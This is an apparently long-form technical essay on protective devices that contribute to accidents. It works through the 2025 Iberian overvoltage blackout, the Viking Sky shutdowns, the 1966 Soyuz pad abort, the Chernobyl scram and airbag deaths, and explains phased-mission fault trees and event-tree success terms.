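A cascade of this kind, which spread through changes in reactive power, blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Reactive power is the flow of energy back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and equipment on an alternating-current grid, without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr), and the active power that customers use in megawatts (MW). By convention, capacitors supply reactive power and coils absorb it. Too much supply raises the voltage, and more absorption lowers it. Overvoltage, which is more voltage than equipment can safely take, can break down insulation and destroy electronics.

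A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, set out the balance, which in simplified form is

net reactive supply from a line ≈ B·V² − X·I²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants of the line. Halving the current cuts the second term to a quarter and leaves the first almost unchanged, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

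Generators can absorb reactive power too. In Spain, however, renewable plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their active power regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 0.2 MVAr per megawatt it produces. When it produces less, it also absorbs less, even if the voltage is already too high.

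### The Iberian blackout

A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, investigated the blackout and published its final report in March 2026. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report. In ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called it the first European blackout driven by overvoltage.

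In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two bouts of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung rhythmically. Operators in Spain and France calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but both measures also raised the voltage. Because the voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, before the voltage began to climb, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

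| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
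| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, trips and the grid collapses |

The three groups of disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Power Magazine reports a larger total of more than 2,500 MW in roughly 78 seconds. That period starts at 12:32:00, so the total appears to include the earlier reductions in output.

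Each disconnection removed reactive power absorption as well as generation. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped, and the trip removed all of that at once. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction over the previous minute, which took 48 seconds, had changed the reactive balance by only about 100 MVAr. The next large group disconnected 19 seconds after the Granada trip, and another followed within about a second.

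Small rooftop solar systems added to the problem. Data from inverter manufacturers show that many of them disconnected as the voltage rose. Homes that had been using their own solar power then drew power from the grid instead, which left some transmission lines more lightly loaded. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems.

The lines to France tripped because their protection detected that the two sides had fallen out of step. This cut Spain and Portugal off from outside help, but T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe. The disconnection probably did more good than harm for the continent as a whole.

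### Which disconnections broke the rules

Some of the plants that disconnected were legally allowed to. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV for short periods, while most of Europe keeps to a range of 380 to 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore lawfully disconnect at the highest permitted grid voltage, while the others had a margin of 5 kV.

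Other plants disconnected too early. The panel found that some generators had overvoltage limits set below the required level, and that some tripped immediately, without the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The Spanish government's investigation had reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reported its finding that some plants disconnected before the voltage passed the legal limits and others only afterwards, to protect their equipment.

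The Granada trip is harder to classify. The 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV at the time, within even the stricter European range. But overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or in the local network that collects power from several plants. A transformer separates that network from the main grid, so the voltage behind it can be too high while the main grid's is normal. Albustami and Taha point out that control rooms generally don't monitor this voltage. The grid could therefore be one event away from a cascade even when all of an operator's readings are within limits.

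Nobody has a complete count of which trips were lawful and which were premature. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the panel did not know what had caused most of the trips in the last group when it published its factual report in October 2025. The evidence shows that wrong settings contributed, but not how many of the 2,010 megawatts they account for.

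### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

Spain and Portugal had automatic defences against a shortage of power. When generators go offline, the remaining ones slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. Relays then disconnect pumps, followed by blocks of customers, until demand matches supply again. The panel confirmed that these defences worked as designed.

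The grid's emergency measures failed because they responded to falling frequency, while the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. By the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger the measures, all three large groups of generators had disconnected. More spinning mass on the grid would have slowed the fall in frequency, but in the panel's simulations it did not keep Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

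Load shedding may also have made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and lightens the load on the lines, and both effects raise the voltage. The Spanish government's investigators thought this might have happened. Albustami and Taha, drawing on the panel's final report, list the disconnection of load and pumps among the factors that raised the voltage in the last minute, and note that overvoltage was already widespread before load shedding began. The panel's simplified diagram of causes also includes a further loss of absorption by loads. None of these accounts quantifies the effect. Because it came so late, load shedding can't have started the cascade, and it probably did little to change the outcome.

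A smaller blackout in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025 shows that load shedding can also fail against a shortage of power. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how the disconnection of an overloaded 220 kV line caused the affected area's two remaining connections to trip. The isolated area had far more demand than generation, and it collapsed immediately because load shedding could not make up the difference. The cause was overloaded lines rather than high voltage, but again one disconnection made the next one necessary.

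### The Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway, with 1,374 people aboard. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) reconstructed the accident in *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024). Four diesel generators powered the ship's electric propulsion motors. One was out of service with a broken turbocharger, and the other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipes, the pumps drew in air, and the oil pressure dropped.

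At 13:37 the low-pressure alarm sounded on generator 4, and the control system automatically moved part of its load to generators 1 and 2. The alarm cleared within a minute. At 13:45 generator 4 shut down, followed seconds later by generator 2. When the ship slowed to below 6 knots, its stabilisers (fins that reduce rolling) retracted automatically. The largest rolls increased from about 6 degrees to about 12, which must have made it harder to keep oil over the suction pipes. The crew restarted generator 2 at 13:56, but less than three minutes later it and generator 1 shut down, and the ship blacked out.

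The anchors did not hold, and the Viking Sky drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. The crew took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running with enough power to move ahead. By then the ship had come within about one ship's length (228 metres) of running aground, a distance it would cover in just under two minutes at that speed. Without propulsion, it would have grounded before the first helicopter or tug arrived.

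The shutdowns almost certainly prevented some damage to the engines. Pressurized oil keeps the moving surfaces in an engine's bearings apart. Without it, the bearings overheat and can seize, and a seized engine can't be restarted at sea in half an hour. The Viking Sky's engines did restart, and they took the ship away from the rocks. If the engines had run until they failed, the ship might have kept its propulsion for a few more minutes and then lost it permanently.

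How soon the engines would have failed is uncertain. The pressure drop at 13:37 lasted less than a minute, so the oil supply was at least sometimes intermittent, and an engine may survive a short interruption but not one of ten minutes. If the engines could have run long enough for the crew to add oil, the shutdowns did more harm than good. But the crew did not know that low oil was the problem, and NSIA noted in its safety recommendations, *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), that it was hard to understand why they took so long to start adding oil. A few extra minutes would therefore probably not have been enough.

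Having several engines did not help, because the same fault, low oil, affected all of them. This is a common-cause failure like those that defeat voting among sensors, except that here every pressure reading was correct. NSIA concluded that the Viking Sky should not have left port with one generator out of service, but accepted that a fourth engine with low oil might also have stopped. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates Norwegian ships, thought it probably would have. The shutdown of one engine also shifted load to the others and slowed the ship, but this small cascade mattered much less than the low oil.

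### Were the shutdowns to blame?

Spanish electricity companies object that the focus on disconnections hides the real cause of the blackout. Their trade association, Aelec, blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for failing to arrange enough voltage control, according to the Energy Institute. In a review sponsored by the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, the power-industry research institute EPRI similarly described frequent overvoltage disconnections on the Spanish grid as symptoms of a wider failure to control voltage.

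The panel's findings support much of this. In its simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But the generating companies were responsible for some of the missing voltage control, since several large conventional generators reached their required reactive output less than 75 per cent of the time. Spain's regulator has not settled on one responsible company either. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), its few "very serious" cases include one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and another against Iberdrola.

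Poor voltage control and the plant disconnections both contributed to the blackout. Without the high voltage, the protection would not have disconnected the plants. Had the plants stayed connected, they would have kept absorbing reactive power, and the voltage would have risen less. A prime implicant for the blackout, meaning a minimal set of conditions sufficient to cause it, would therefore have to include both weak voltage control and working overvoltage protection.

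Correct settings alone may not have prevented the blackout. Spanish voltage spent 16 seconds above 1.1 times its nominal value, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report. On a 400 kV grid that means above 440 kV, where even the plants with the strictest obligations could lawfully disconnect. The premature trips helped to push the voltage that high, but it might have risen that far without them.

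The objection is stronger for the Viking Sky. Simulations for NSIA indicated that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had held the highest oil level that the engine manufacturer recommended. The investigators and the regulator disagree about whether the tank design met international rules, but agree that there was too little oil. The shutdowns responded to a real threat to the engines, and leaving them running might have ended worse. The case shows how dangerous it can be for a ship when protection stops every engine at once, but it does not show that the protection was a mistake. The Iberian blackout is therefore better evidence that protection can make an accident more likely.

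### Keeping machines running for longer

The most direct remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that a machine must stay connected through a disturbance of a given size for a given time. The panel recommended that small solar systems be required to ride through high voltage, and told grid operators to check the settings at larger plants. Britain tightened its rules after a power cut in August 2019. In *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, the British grid operator NESO describes compliance checks every five years and says it can keep a plant off the grid until the plant passes. NESO still regards generators on local networks as an emerging problem.

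The effectiveness of a ride-through rule depends on the margin between normal operating voltage and the voltage at which plants may disconnect. The panel wants Spain to adopt the European operating ceiling of 420 kV, which would widen this margin from 0 to 5 kV under the old rules to 15 to 20 kV. This would make a cascade less likely without exposing any generator to a higher voltage. Raising the disconnection limits instead would shift more of the risk to plant owners, who would have to buy equipment that can withstand higher voltages.

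Time delays help against short spikes, but during a steady rise like the one in Spain, a delay of a second or two helps only if something else lowers the voltage in the meantime. The panel judged that manual control was too slow to have worked in the last 38 seconds. It therefore recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and having renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Some electronic devices can adjust reactive power within a few tenths of a second.

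Settings also need coordination across the grid, because a limit that is reasonable for one plant may be dangerous if neighbouring plants are close to their own limits. Albustami and Taha built a method that calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible event and predicts which plants would trip next. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to further trips within the relays' response time. Using it on a real grid would be harder because operators often don't know the relays' settings. The method can allow for missing data, but it then cannot confirm that some plants are safe.

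Where people have time to act, designers can replace a trip with an alarm and leave the decision to the operator. On the Viking Sky, the first low-oil alarm sounded more than 36 hours before the blackout. Five more, along with the low-pressure alarm, followed on the three working engines before the first shutdown. The engineers acknowledged the alarms but did nothing, because they usually cleared within a minute or so and the crew had stopped trusting the remote tank gauges. Once the power failed, about 1,000 alarms went off in ten seconds, with nothing to separate the critical ones from the rest. If an alarm had replaced the final shutdown, the crew could have chosen between losing propulsion and possibly wrecking the engines, but without knowing which was closer. NSIA recommended more accurate gauges and a redesigned alarm system, and both would be needed before anyone could safely remove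 the trip.

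## Devices that protect in one phase or state and endanger in another

The oil-pressure trips that nearly put the Viking Sky on the rocks would have done no harm in port, even with the same engines, trip settings and low oil. Many operations pass through stages, and equipment that people depend on in one stage can be useless or dangerous in the next. Reliability engineers call such an operation a phased mission.

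### How phased-mission analysis works

A flight is the usual example of a phased mission. *Phased mission modelling using fault tree analysis* (La Band and Andrews, 2004) divides it into taxiing, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, landing and taxiing back. A part can fail in one phase and cause trouble only in a later one. If the landing gear jams during cruise, for instance, the aircraft flies normally until it has to land. An engineer therefore can't find the chance of completing a mission by multiplying the chances of completing each phase. That would assume that every part starts every phase in working order, and the answer would be too optimistic.

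To fail in phase j, a mission must first survive phases 1 to j − 1. Let Fⱼ mean that the conditions for failure in phase j are present. Then

failure in phase j = ¬F₁ AND ¬F₂ AND … AND ¬Fⱼ₋₁ AND Fⱼ.

The terms marked ¬ need NOT gates, so the fault tree for any phase after the first can be non-coherent. A non-coherent tree has prime implicants instead of minimal cut sets.

Suppose a drone needs a catapult and its own motor to take off, but only the motor to cruise. The catapult fails in 10 per cent of launches. A motor that runs for a whole mission has a 10 per cent chance of failing during take-off and a further 10 per cent chance of failing during cruise, so 80 per cent of motors last to the end. Write C for a catapult failure, M₁ for a motor failure during take-off and M₂ for one during cruise. Take-off fails if either C or M₁ occurs:

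Q₁ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

The drone fails in cruise if it gets into the air and its motor then stops. Getting into the air requires ¬C and ¬M₁. But a motor that stops in cruise can't have stopped earlier, so M₂ already implies ¬M₁, and the prime implicant is {¬C, M₂}. Its probability is

Q₂ = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A drone can't fail in both phases, so the two figures add up to a 28 per cent chance that the mission fails. The table compares this with a catapult that never fails.

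| | Catapult fails 10% of the time | Catapult never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at take-off | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Failure in cruise | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Failure of the mission | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Failure in cruise, among drones that take off | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |

The better catapult leads to more crashes in cruise only because more drones fly. It has no effect on a drone that is already in the air, even though the increase in crashes looks like harm done by a working part.

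The earliest fault-tree method for phased missions, by Esary and Ziehms, turns the whole mission into a single phase. It drops the motor from the take-off tree, because a motor that breaks at take-off is still broken in cruise and would end the mission then. The mission therefore fails if the catapult fails or if the motor fails at any time, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This total is correct, but the method doesn't separate the 19 missions in 100 that end on the ground from the 9 that end in a crash. Somani and Trivedi used Boolean algebra to handle missions in which equipment, failure rates and success criteria change between phases.

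La Band and Andrews wanted a separate figure for each phase because failures in different phases can have very different consequences. They convert each tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the parts. No two paths through the chart overlap, so their probabilities can be added. This avoids the upper-bound formulas that become unreliable when a tree contains NOT gates.

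### When the action itself changes from helpful to harmful

An engineer can check whether a NOT term reflects a physical danger by looking only at missions that reach the phase in question. If the device's action still raises the accident rate among those missions, the danger is physical. The catapult does not meet this condition, because its reliability makes no difference among drones that take off.

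The earlier comparison of a (the accident risk if the device acts) with b (the risk if it does not) then needs separate figures for each phase. Let nⱼ be the expected number of times the device acts in phase j. The device changes the expected number of accidents by

n₁(a₁ − b₁) + n₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Because one term can be strongly negative while another is positive, a device with a good overall record can still be dangerous in one phase, especially one in which its designers didn't expect it to act. The formula also applies to states that don't follow a fixed order, such as where a passenger is sitting.

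### The Soyuz escape rocket, 1966

Soyuz spacecraft have an escape rocket at the top that pulls the capsule away from a failing launcher. On 14 December 1966, the escape rocket on an uncrewed Soyuz, the second to attempt a flight, fired while the launcher stood on the pad at Baikonur with people working around it. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*, automatic checks had stopped the launch at ignition after finding a problem in one of the boosters, which engineers later blamed on a faulty oxygen valve. The launch team then switched off most of the rocket's systems and went out to secure it.

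The gyroscopes in the rocket's guidance system kept spinning under their own momentum, as they could for 40 minutes. The escape system still had power because its designers wanted it to save a crew on the pad as well as in flight.

A spinning gyroscope keeps its direction relative to the stars. During ascent, sensors measure the angle between the rocket and the gyroscope. A large angle means that the rocket has veered off course, and it triggers the escape rocket. On the ground, the rocket was turning with the Earth while the gyroscopes kept their direction, so the angle grew and passed the limit about 27 minutes after the aborted launch. The Earth turns nearly 7 degrees in that time, which is consistent with the seven-degree limit in an early theory that a service arm had tilted the rocket too far.

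The escape rocket pulled the capsule clear, and the capsule landed by parachute within about a kilometre. But the explosive charges that separated the capsule from the launcher also ignited flammable coolant spilling from severed pipes that the pumps were still feeding. The fire spread to the spacecraft's hydrogen peroxide tanks and then to the launcher's propellant. It took about two minutes to move down the rocket, so most people had time to run. An officer who sheltered behind a wall at the edge of the pad suffocated. Two conscripts whom the army sent to check the passages under the pad died the next day after breathing oxygen vapour there.

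The escape system activated when no escape was needed, which is called a spurious trip, but none of its parts had malfunctioned. The sensors had measured the angle correctly. Voting among several gyroscopes would not have prevented the trip, because the Earth's rotation would have changed all their readings in the same way. The angle showed that the rocket was off course only if the rocket was flying, and the trigger did not check whether it was.

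Engineers had some warning of the fire. Three days earlier, a test of the escape system at another site had also cut the coolant lines and started a fire. That fire stayed small because the test vehicle's peroxide tanks were empty and its pumps were not running. The engineers thought the escape rocket was very unlikely to fire on the pad, and the launch deadline left no time to study the result.

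### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the same action could slow the nuclear reaction or speed it up, depending on the state of the reactor. The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows through channels in a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries away heat but also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil more water. Engineers say that a change that pushes the power up adds positive reactivity, and one that pushes it down adds negative reactivity.

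Operators controlled the reaction with rods of boron carbide, a strong neutron absorber. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the second report on the accident by the agency's safety advisory group, describes the flaw in most of these rods. A length of graphite, called a displacer, hung below each absorber. When operators pulled the absorber out of the core, the graphite took its place and kept water out of the channel, so moving the rod had a greater effect on the reaction.

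The displacer was shorter than the core, however. The core was 7 metres high, and with the rod fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. When the rod began to descend, two things happened:

- At the top of the core, the absorber replaced water. This reduced reactivity only slightly, because a rod has little effect near the edge of the core.
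- At the bottom, graphite pushed out the water. This removed an absorber and increased reactivity there.

The rods took up to 18 seconds to go all the way in because water in the narrow channels slowed them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives their maximum speed as 0.4 metres a second, at which the graphite would have needed about three seconds to push the water out of the bottom of the channel.

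This "positive scram" effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown) depended on how power was distributed in the core. In *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, Chan and Dastur (1989) calculated the effect of inserting the rods under different vertical distributions of neutrons. Inserting them reduced reactivity from the start if the distribution peaked in the middle, but added reactivity if it dipped there, as it does when the upper and lower parts of the core behave like separate reactors. The exact depth of the dip made little difference.

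The reactor was in the second condition that night. Operators were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. A long period at half power, followed by a sharp drop, had left a buildup of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, in the core. To recover some power, the operators withdrew almost all the rods. The xenon was most concentrated in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves were running almost independently.

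#### The missing margin

Limits on the operating reactivity margin should have ruled out this state. The margin expresses the absorption provided by the rods still in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rules required the chief engineer's permission to run below 26 rods and a shutdown at 15 or fewer. Later calculations put the margin at 8 rods about a minute before the shutdown.

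The operators almost certainly didn't know the value of this margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. They also thought the margin only kept enough rods available to balance power across the core, but it determined whether the shutdown would work as well. The IAEA points out that even the rule was a poor guide, because 15 rods' worth of absorption could be in the wrong places. By the time the margin fell to the level that required a shutdown, shutting down immediately could already be dangerous.

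Engineers had seen the effect three years earlier, in 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and they saw it that same year at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. According to the IAEA, the chief design engineer told other RBMK plants about the discovery and promised design changes and limits on withdrawing rods completely, but neither followed. Nuclear Engineering International, however, reports that nobody told the operators. Both accounts could be true if the warning reached the plants' managers but not the operators.

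#### What caused the surge

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and four of the eight main pumps began to slow. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. Power reached an estimated 140 to 400 times its normal maximum and destroyed the reactor.

The timing fits the rod effect well, but the pumps had also been slowing for 36 seconds, and the reduced water flow would have produced more steam. Experts disagree about how much each contributed. Chan and Dastur thought it likely that the shutdown had added reactivity and started the surge, unless many absorbers were still in the core. Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) modelled several arrangements of fuel and rods and found that boiling contributed the most reactivity, while the rods "played only a minor role". The IAEA called the rods "probably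 a decisive contributory factor", but added that nobody knows for certain what began the surge.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Landeyro and Buccafurni added up the sources of reactivity over the whole accident, whereas Chan and Dastur asked what set it off. In a reactor where steam raises power and higher power makes more steam, a small addition of reactivity from the rods could start a surge that boiling then drives. Early modelling also suggests that the rods played a role. Some analysts in 1986 could not reproduce the recorded surge from steam alone, so they looked for a second mechanism.

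The discovery also changed the assessment of a trip that the operators had disabled, which would have shut the reactor down automatically when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the IAEA's advisory group wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor. The group withdrew that judgement in 1992 because the trip would have inserted the same rods into the same core. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that blocking the trip only delayed the accident, by 39 seconds.

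There is strong evidence that the shutdown could add reactivity, since engineers measured the effect before the accident and calculated it afterwards. It is only probable, however, that the accident on 26 April would not have happened if nobody had pressed the button. The reactor was already so unstable that, according to the IAEA, a disturbance in the pumps or a burst fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident. In the terms used earlier, b was far from zero that night.

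### Airbags and people sitting too close

A frontal airbag has to fill before the occupant's head reaches the dashboard or steering wheel, so early American airbags deployed at 140 to 200 miles an hour. The bag cushions someone sitting well back, but it hits someone leaning against the dashboard while it is still expanding, and the blow can be fatal even in a minor crash.

By November 1996 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, had identified 31 children and a 98-year-old woman killed by passenger airbags. It had also found 19 minor or moderate crashes in which an airbag killed the driver. The children had moved forward before the bag deployed, and most likely died of head or neck injuries caused by the bag. Infants in rear-facing seats are at particular risk because the seat puts their heads close to the dashboard.

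Around the same time, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved almost 1,500 lives, including 569 in 1995 alone. That is roughly 30 lives saved for each of the 51 known deaths caused by airbags. The ratio may be too favourable, because investigators counted deaths in crashes mild enough to identify the airbag as the cause, and deaths caused by airbags in severe crashes are much harder to identify.

A single figure for the effect of airbags, even an accurate one, would hide differences between groups. In an evaluation that updated its 1992 and 1994 work, NHTSA found that airbags reduced driver deaths by about 11 per cent and that passenger airbags saved lives among people aged 13 or older. Drivers aged 70 or older benefited less, and perhaps not at all. For children up to 12 in the front seat, preliminary figures showed a higher risk of death with a passenger airbag than without one. NHTSA had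 little data on children, but the increase was consistent with what its crash investigators were finding.

Manufacturers responded by changing how far the bags extended towards the occupant, placing them further away, and using tethers and different inflators. The old certification test had made these changes difficult because it required a bag to protect an unbelted occupant in a crash into a barrier, so NHTSA let manufacturers use a sled test instead. With the redesigned bags, children up to 12 in the front seat were 45 per cent less likely to die in frontal crashes than with first-generation bags.

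The number of deaths continued to rise, but more slowly. By the start of 2003, investigators had confirmed the deaths of 141 children, 76 drivers and 10 adult passengers, 227 people in all. The total for children had reached 154 by April 2005, according to NHTSA's *Counts for Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons*. The count for children rose by about 18 a year between late 1996 and the start of 2003, and by about 6 a year after that. Redesign does not explain the whole slowdown, since parents also had reason to move children to the back seat, and investigators often confirmed a death months after it happened.

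### Making the action depend on the state

The obvious remedy is to let a device act only in the states where it helps. For example, a car could weigh the front passenger and switch off the airbag for a child. But a sensor error could then leave the airbag on for a child, which is the original danger, or switch it off for an adult who needs it.

Let w be the share of activations that happen in the harmful state, h the deaths that each of these causes on average, and g the lives that each of the other activations saves. Let m be the chance that the sensor misses the harmful state and x the chance that it reports that state wrongly. Adding the sensor saves lives overall if

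(1 − w)·g·x < w·h·(1 − m).

The left side is the protection lost through false reports, and the right side is the harm avoided. In an invented example, an airbag saves 20 lives per 10,000 crashes when the passenger sits well back and kills 30 people per 10,000 when the passenger is too close. The sensor misses one in five of those who are too close. If 10 per cent of passengers are too close, the sensor is worth adding as long as it wrongly switches off the bag for fewer than 13 per cent of the others. If only 1 per cent are too close, that limit drops to 1.2 per cent. The sensor therefore has to be more accurate when the dangerous state is rarer, and engineers have fewer cases for testing it.

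After the 1966 accident, Soyuz engineers planned to block all in-flight emergency commands until the rocket had confirmed lift-off, which is relatively easy to sense. They also planned to give the launch team a way to disarm the escape rocket remotely before anyone approached. Blocking the commands makes the escape system depend on the lift-off signal. If the system would otherwise fail in one emergency in 100, and the signal fails to arrive in one flight in 1,000, the chance that the system fails in an emergency rises from 1 to about 1.1 per cent. This small increase in risk is worth accepting to prevent the gyroscopes from firing the escape rocket on the pad.

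Safeguards against accidental firing can also delay an escape system when it is needed. On 26 September 1983, a Soyuz launcher caught fire on the pad with two cosmonauts, Titov and Strekalov, on board. They could not fire the escape rocket themselves. According to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz T-10A* (2019), the launch team had to use a backup radio link that required simultaneous commands from two places to prevent accidental firing. They sent the command about ten seconds after someone first noticed the fire, and the system activated 1.2 seconds later, with flames already around the rocket. Both men survived, and as RussianSpaceWeb recounts, the launcher exploded below them. The same escape system had killed three people on the pad in 1966, but switching it off until lift-off would have been the wrong remedy, because Titov and Strekalov needed it before then.

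A measurement of a system's state also has to be recent enough to use. At Chernobyl, one rule depended on the reactor's reactivity margin, but the operators' figure for it could be 15 minutes old, and the reactor could change within seconds. The improvements later reported to the IAEA included a numerical display of the margin in the control room.

The more important changes at the RBMK plants made the reactors less dependent on the rule. Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and enriched the fuel to 2.4 per cent, which weakened the link between steam and power. They also sped up the shutdown and changed where the withdrawn rods sat relative to the core. Softer airbags work on the same principle, since they do less harm to someone who is too close even if no sensor detects that person.

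Making a device harmless even in the wrong state is usually the better remedy where possible, because it still works when nobody knows what state the system is in. But some devices need the force that makes them dangerous. The Soyuz escape motor produced 785 kilonewtons of thrust, and a motor gentle enough to be harmless to people on the pad could not have pulled the capsule clear in 1983. Its safety therefore depends on a correct reading of the situation. The same is true of reverse thrust on an airliner, which shortens a landing but can be disastrous in the air, and of an automated car's pullover after a crash, which is safe only if nobody is trapped underneath.

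## Safety actions that succeed and open a new path to an accident

Many emergency actions suit the situation and succeed, but create a new danger that other equipment then has to control. For example, closing an isolation valve on a gas pipe cuts off a leak, but the pipe then depends on a relief valve that did not matter before. Engineers use event trees to look for such sequences.

### How an event tree counts successes

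To build an event tree, an analyst picks an initiating event, estimates how often it happens, and lists the safety functions in the order they are needed. Each function adds a branch point, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* (Andrews and Dunnett, 2000) gives the example of a gas release on an offshore platform. The functions are gas detection, two sets of isolation valves, and blowdown valves that send the trapped gas to a flare. If detection fails, the other functions never receive a signal, so that path has no further branches and the tree has nine outcomes instead of sixteen.

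If the functions fail independently, the frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way. Suppose gas escapes once every ten years and each function works 95 per cent of the time. The path on which detection and both sets of isolation valves work but blowdown fails has a frequency of

0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0043 a year,

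or about once in 230 years. Successes enter this product in the same way as failures. If better maintenance makes the isolation valves work 99 per cent of the time, the frequency of this path rises to about once in 215 years, while the paths on which isolation fails become rarer. Whether the platform is safer overall depends on how bad each outcome is.

### Why a success branch needs NOT logic

Multiplying branch probabilities gives wrong results when the functions share parts. On the platform, one set of relay contacts appears in the fault trees for both sets of isolation valves and for blowdown.

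A smaller example shows the problem. Isolation fails if a shared relay r or its own part a fails. Blowdown fails if r or its own part b fails. Each part fails 5 per cent of the time. Isolation therefore works with probability 0.9025 and blowdown fails with probability 0.0975, and multiplying the two suggests that isolation works while blowdown fails in 8.8 per cent of cases. But if isolation works, the relay must be working too, so blowdown can have failed only through b. The correct condition is

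¬r AND ¬a AND b,

which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent.

The analyst finds this condition by combining the fault tree for blowdown failure with the negation of the fault tree for isolation failure. The negation of "r or a has failed" is "r and a both work", so the combined tree contains NOT gates and is non-coherent. As in the gas turbine example, no working part causes harm, and ¬r only excludes cases that belong to another path.

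### Shortcuts and their errors

A large plant model has far too many prime implicants to list, so analysts use approximations. The crudest is the coherent approximation, which sets the probability of every success to 1. In the relay example this gives 9.75 per cent, more than twice the correct figure.

A better shortcut deletes any combination of failures that contradicts a success on the path. A broken relay would have stopped isolation, so the analyst removes r and keeps b, which gives 5 per cent. This is still 11 per cent too high because it ignores the chance that r or a has failed. *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models* (Knudsen, Smith and Calley, 2022) describes this "delete term" method as the default in SAPHIRE, a program for nuclear risk assessment.

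The size of the error depends mainly on how often parts fail. In the relay example, the delete-term method would overstate the path's probability by only 0.2 per cent if each part failed once in a thousand demands, but would double it if each part failed 30 per cent of the time.

Andrews and Dunnett calculated the error for their platform, assuming that each component works 95 per cent of the time. Treating the remaining successes as certain overstated the likelihood of the affected outcomes by between 10.7 and 23.4 per cent. The variation in the error may matter more than its size, because it changes how the outcomes compare and can lead a company to spend money on addressing the wrong one.

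Jahanian solved the gas-leak example in three ways, setting all four probabilities to 0.05. As before, L is the leak, V is a stuck isolation valve, I is ignition near the leak, and R is a failed relief valve.

| Combinations used | Full formula | Usual upper bound | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, V, I} and {L, ¬V, R} | 0.002500 | 0.002494 | 0.002500 |
| {L, V, I} and {L, R}, with the valve's success set to 1 | 0.002619 | 0.002619 | 0.002625 |
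| {L, V, I}, {L, ¬V, R} and {L, R, I} | 0.002500 | 0.002613 | 0.002625 |

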